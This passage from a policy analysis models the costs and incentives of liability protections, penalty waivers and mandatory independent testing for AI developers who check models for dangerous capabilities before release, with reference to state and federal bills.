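The safeguards cost $500,000 if the developer finds the danger before release and $1 million if it finds the danger afterward, because customers have already built products on the model by then. In the second case, the developer also skipped a test it publicly promised to run, which carries a $1 million penalty. The state has a 20% chance of discovering the violation if the developer never runs the test, and a 40% chance if it runs the test late and says nothing.

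| Developer's choice | Expected cost before release | Expected cost after release |
|---|---|---|
| Never test | $1m | $1.2m |
| Test and change nothing | $3.5m | $3.9m |
| Test and fix quietly | $1.75m | $2.65m |
| Test, fix and report, with no credit | $1.75m | $3.25m |
| Test, fix and report, with a penalty waiver | $1.75m | $2.25m |
| Test, fix and report, with protected testing | $0.75m | $1.25m |

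Before release, the waiver is worthless because there is no penalty to waive. After release, it leads a developer that has found a danger to report it instead of fixing it quietly. But the developer would still have been about $1 million better off not testing. This is the same gap as the one between the earlier thresholds of 10 and 30.

Protected testing makes testing before release $250,000 cheaper than not testing. This saving comes from the presumption of reasonable care. If the law only kept the test results out of court, and victims' chance of winning returned to 20%, testing and not testing would both cost $1 million.

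The developer saves even the $250,000 only when there is a danger to find, so a $100,000 test is worthwhile only if the chance of finding the danger is above 40%. After release, protected testing still costs $50,000 more than never testing. Lawmakers could fix that by raising the penalty for skipping the test to $1.5 million, which only a developer that didn't come forward would risk paying.

The table also leaves out the cost of delay. If a weapons finding delays a leading model by a month, the lost sales could easily exceed every figure in the table, and no protection from lawsuits would make up for them.

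### Recklessness, victims and trivial reports

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's objection to immunity applies to any protection that developers can keep while behaving badly. Under SB 813's original defense, a certified developer could have defeated a negligence claim even if it had been careless after getting the certificate. Protected testing is harder to abuse in this way because a developer that finds the danger and changes nothing gets no protection and still expects to pay at least $3.5 million. But it might add weak safeguards that look convincing, so the design depends on the evaluator's ability to recognize them.

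Protected testing before release reduces the compensation victims can expect. If the developer never tests, the expected harm is $5 million and victims expect to recover $1 million, leaving $4 million uncompensated. With protected testing, the expected harm falls to $2.5 million and they expect to recover $250,000, leaving $2.25 million uncompensated. Victims as a group are better off because fewer accidents happen, but anyone who is injured is less likely to be compensated and may take little comfort in the accidents prevented.

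The comparison also changes if the developer would have tested anyway. In that case, victims would have recovered $1.25 million of the $2.5 million without the protection, so it costs them $1 million and prevents no harm. A compensation fund could reduce this loss. Since the 1980s, an American fund paid for by a tax on vaccines has compensated people injured by common vaccines, usually without requiring them to prove fault. A similar tax on AI developers would not discourage testing if they paid the same amount whether or not they tested.

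The risk of too many trivial reports seems smaller. Companies mostly used the EPA's Audit Policy for minor violations, but thousands of companies could use it, while only a small number of developers train the most advanced models. If an office received 1,000 AI reports a year and spent two hours on each, the first reading would take 2,000 hours, or about one full-time job. The office could then concentrate on the few that mattered. A bigger danger is that developers would report everything, including harmless results, to protect themselves. Requiring them to fix what they report, and to have an evaluator check the fix, would make reporting everything expensive.

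### The case for mandatory testing

Lawmakers could avoid much of this by requiring developers to test. In the example, testing before release without any credit costs the developer $850,000 more than not testing, including $100,000 for the test itself. If an independent test report is due on a fixed date, a regulator can see when it hasn't arrived, so a penalty of just over $850,000 would be enough to make testing worthwhile. If the regulator had only a 20% chance of noticing that a developer hadn't tested, the penalty would have to exceed $4.25 million.

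If the law requires developers to run a test, outsiders can tell when one has skipped it. That is a big advantage over criminal law, where nobody outside a company can tell that it has failed to find a bribe. The requirement also deals with the delay that testing causes, because a careful developer no longer loses sales to a competitor that skips the test.

More than a dozen advocacy groups made a similar request of Senate leaders in September 2026. In a letter published by ARI (2026), they argued that AI audits must be mandatory and independent because companies decide how much to reveal when transparency is voluntary. Some developers agree. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a June essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for qualified outsiders to test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks,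 biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He would let the government block a model that failed.

Some mandates would reward developers for not knowing about risks. Senate negotiators considered requiring developers to mitigate "known" major risks, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Unless the law also required testing, a developer could reduce its duties by learning less. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a better idea, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, which would be difficult for a developer that had never tested for biological weapons risks.

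Illinois legislators passed a bill in May 2026 that requires large developers to have annual independent audits, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The audits mainly check whether a developer has met the bill's requirements and followed its own safety framework, so they might miss a danger that the framework doesn't cover. The FRONTIER Act would also have verifiers assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

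The shortage of qualified auditors is a serious obstacle. Despite several attempts, California hadn't passed an audit requirement for AI by July 2026. Business groups told legislators that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no common standards. The Assembly committee accepted that the lack of a framework for auditors was probably the main obstacle, and SB 813 is an attempt to build one. According to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), once Democrats take control of Congress in January, they plan federal legislation that would require independent tests.

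A testing mandate covers only the dangers lawmakers thought to list, so protected testing would still be useful. Lawmakers could require tests for known dangers, such as biological weapons, and protect developers only when they search for others. This would follow the Justice Department's principle that companies shouldn't get credit for what they already had to do. But victims could then use the results of the required tests against the developer, giving it a reason to run them badly. An independent evaluator with full access to the model should therefore choose and run those tests.
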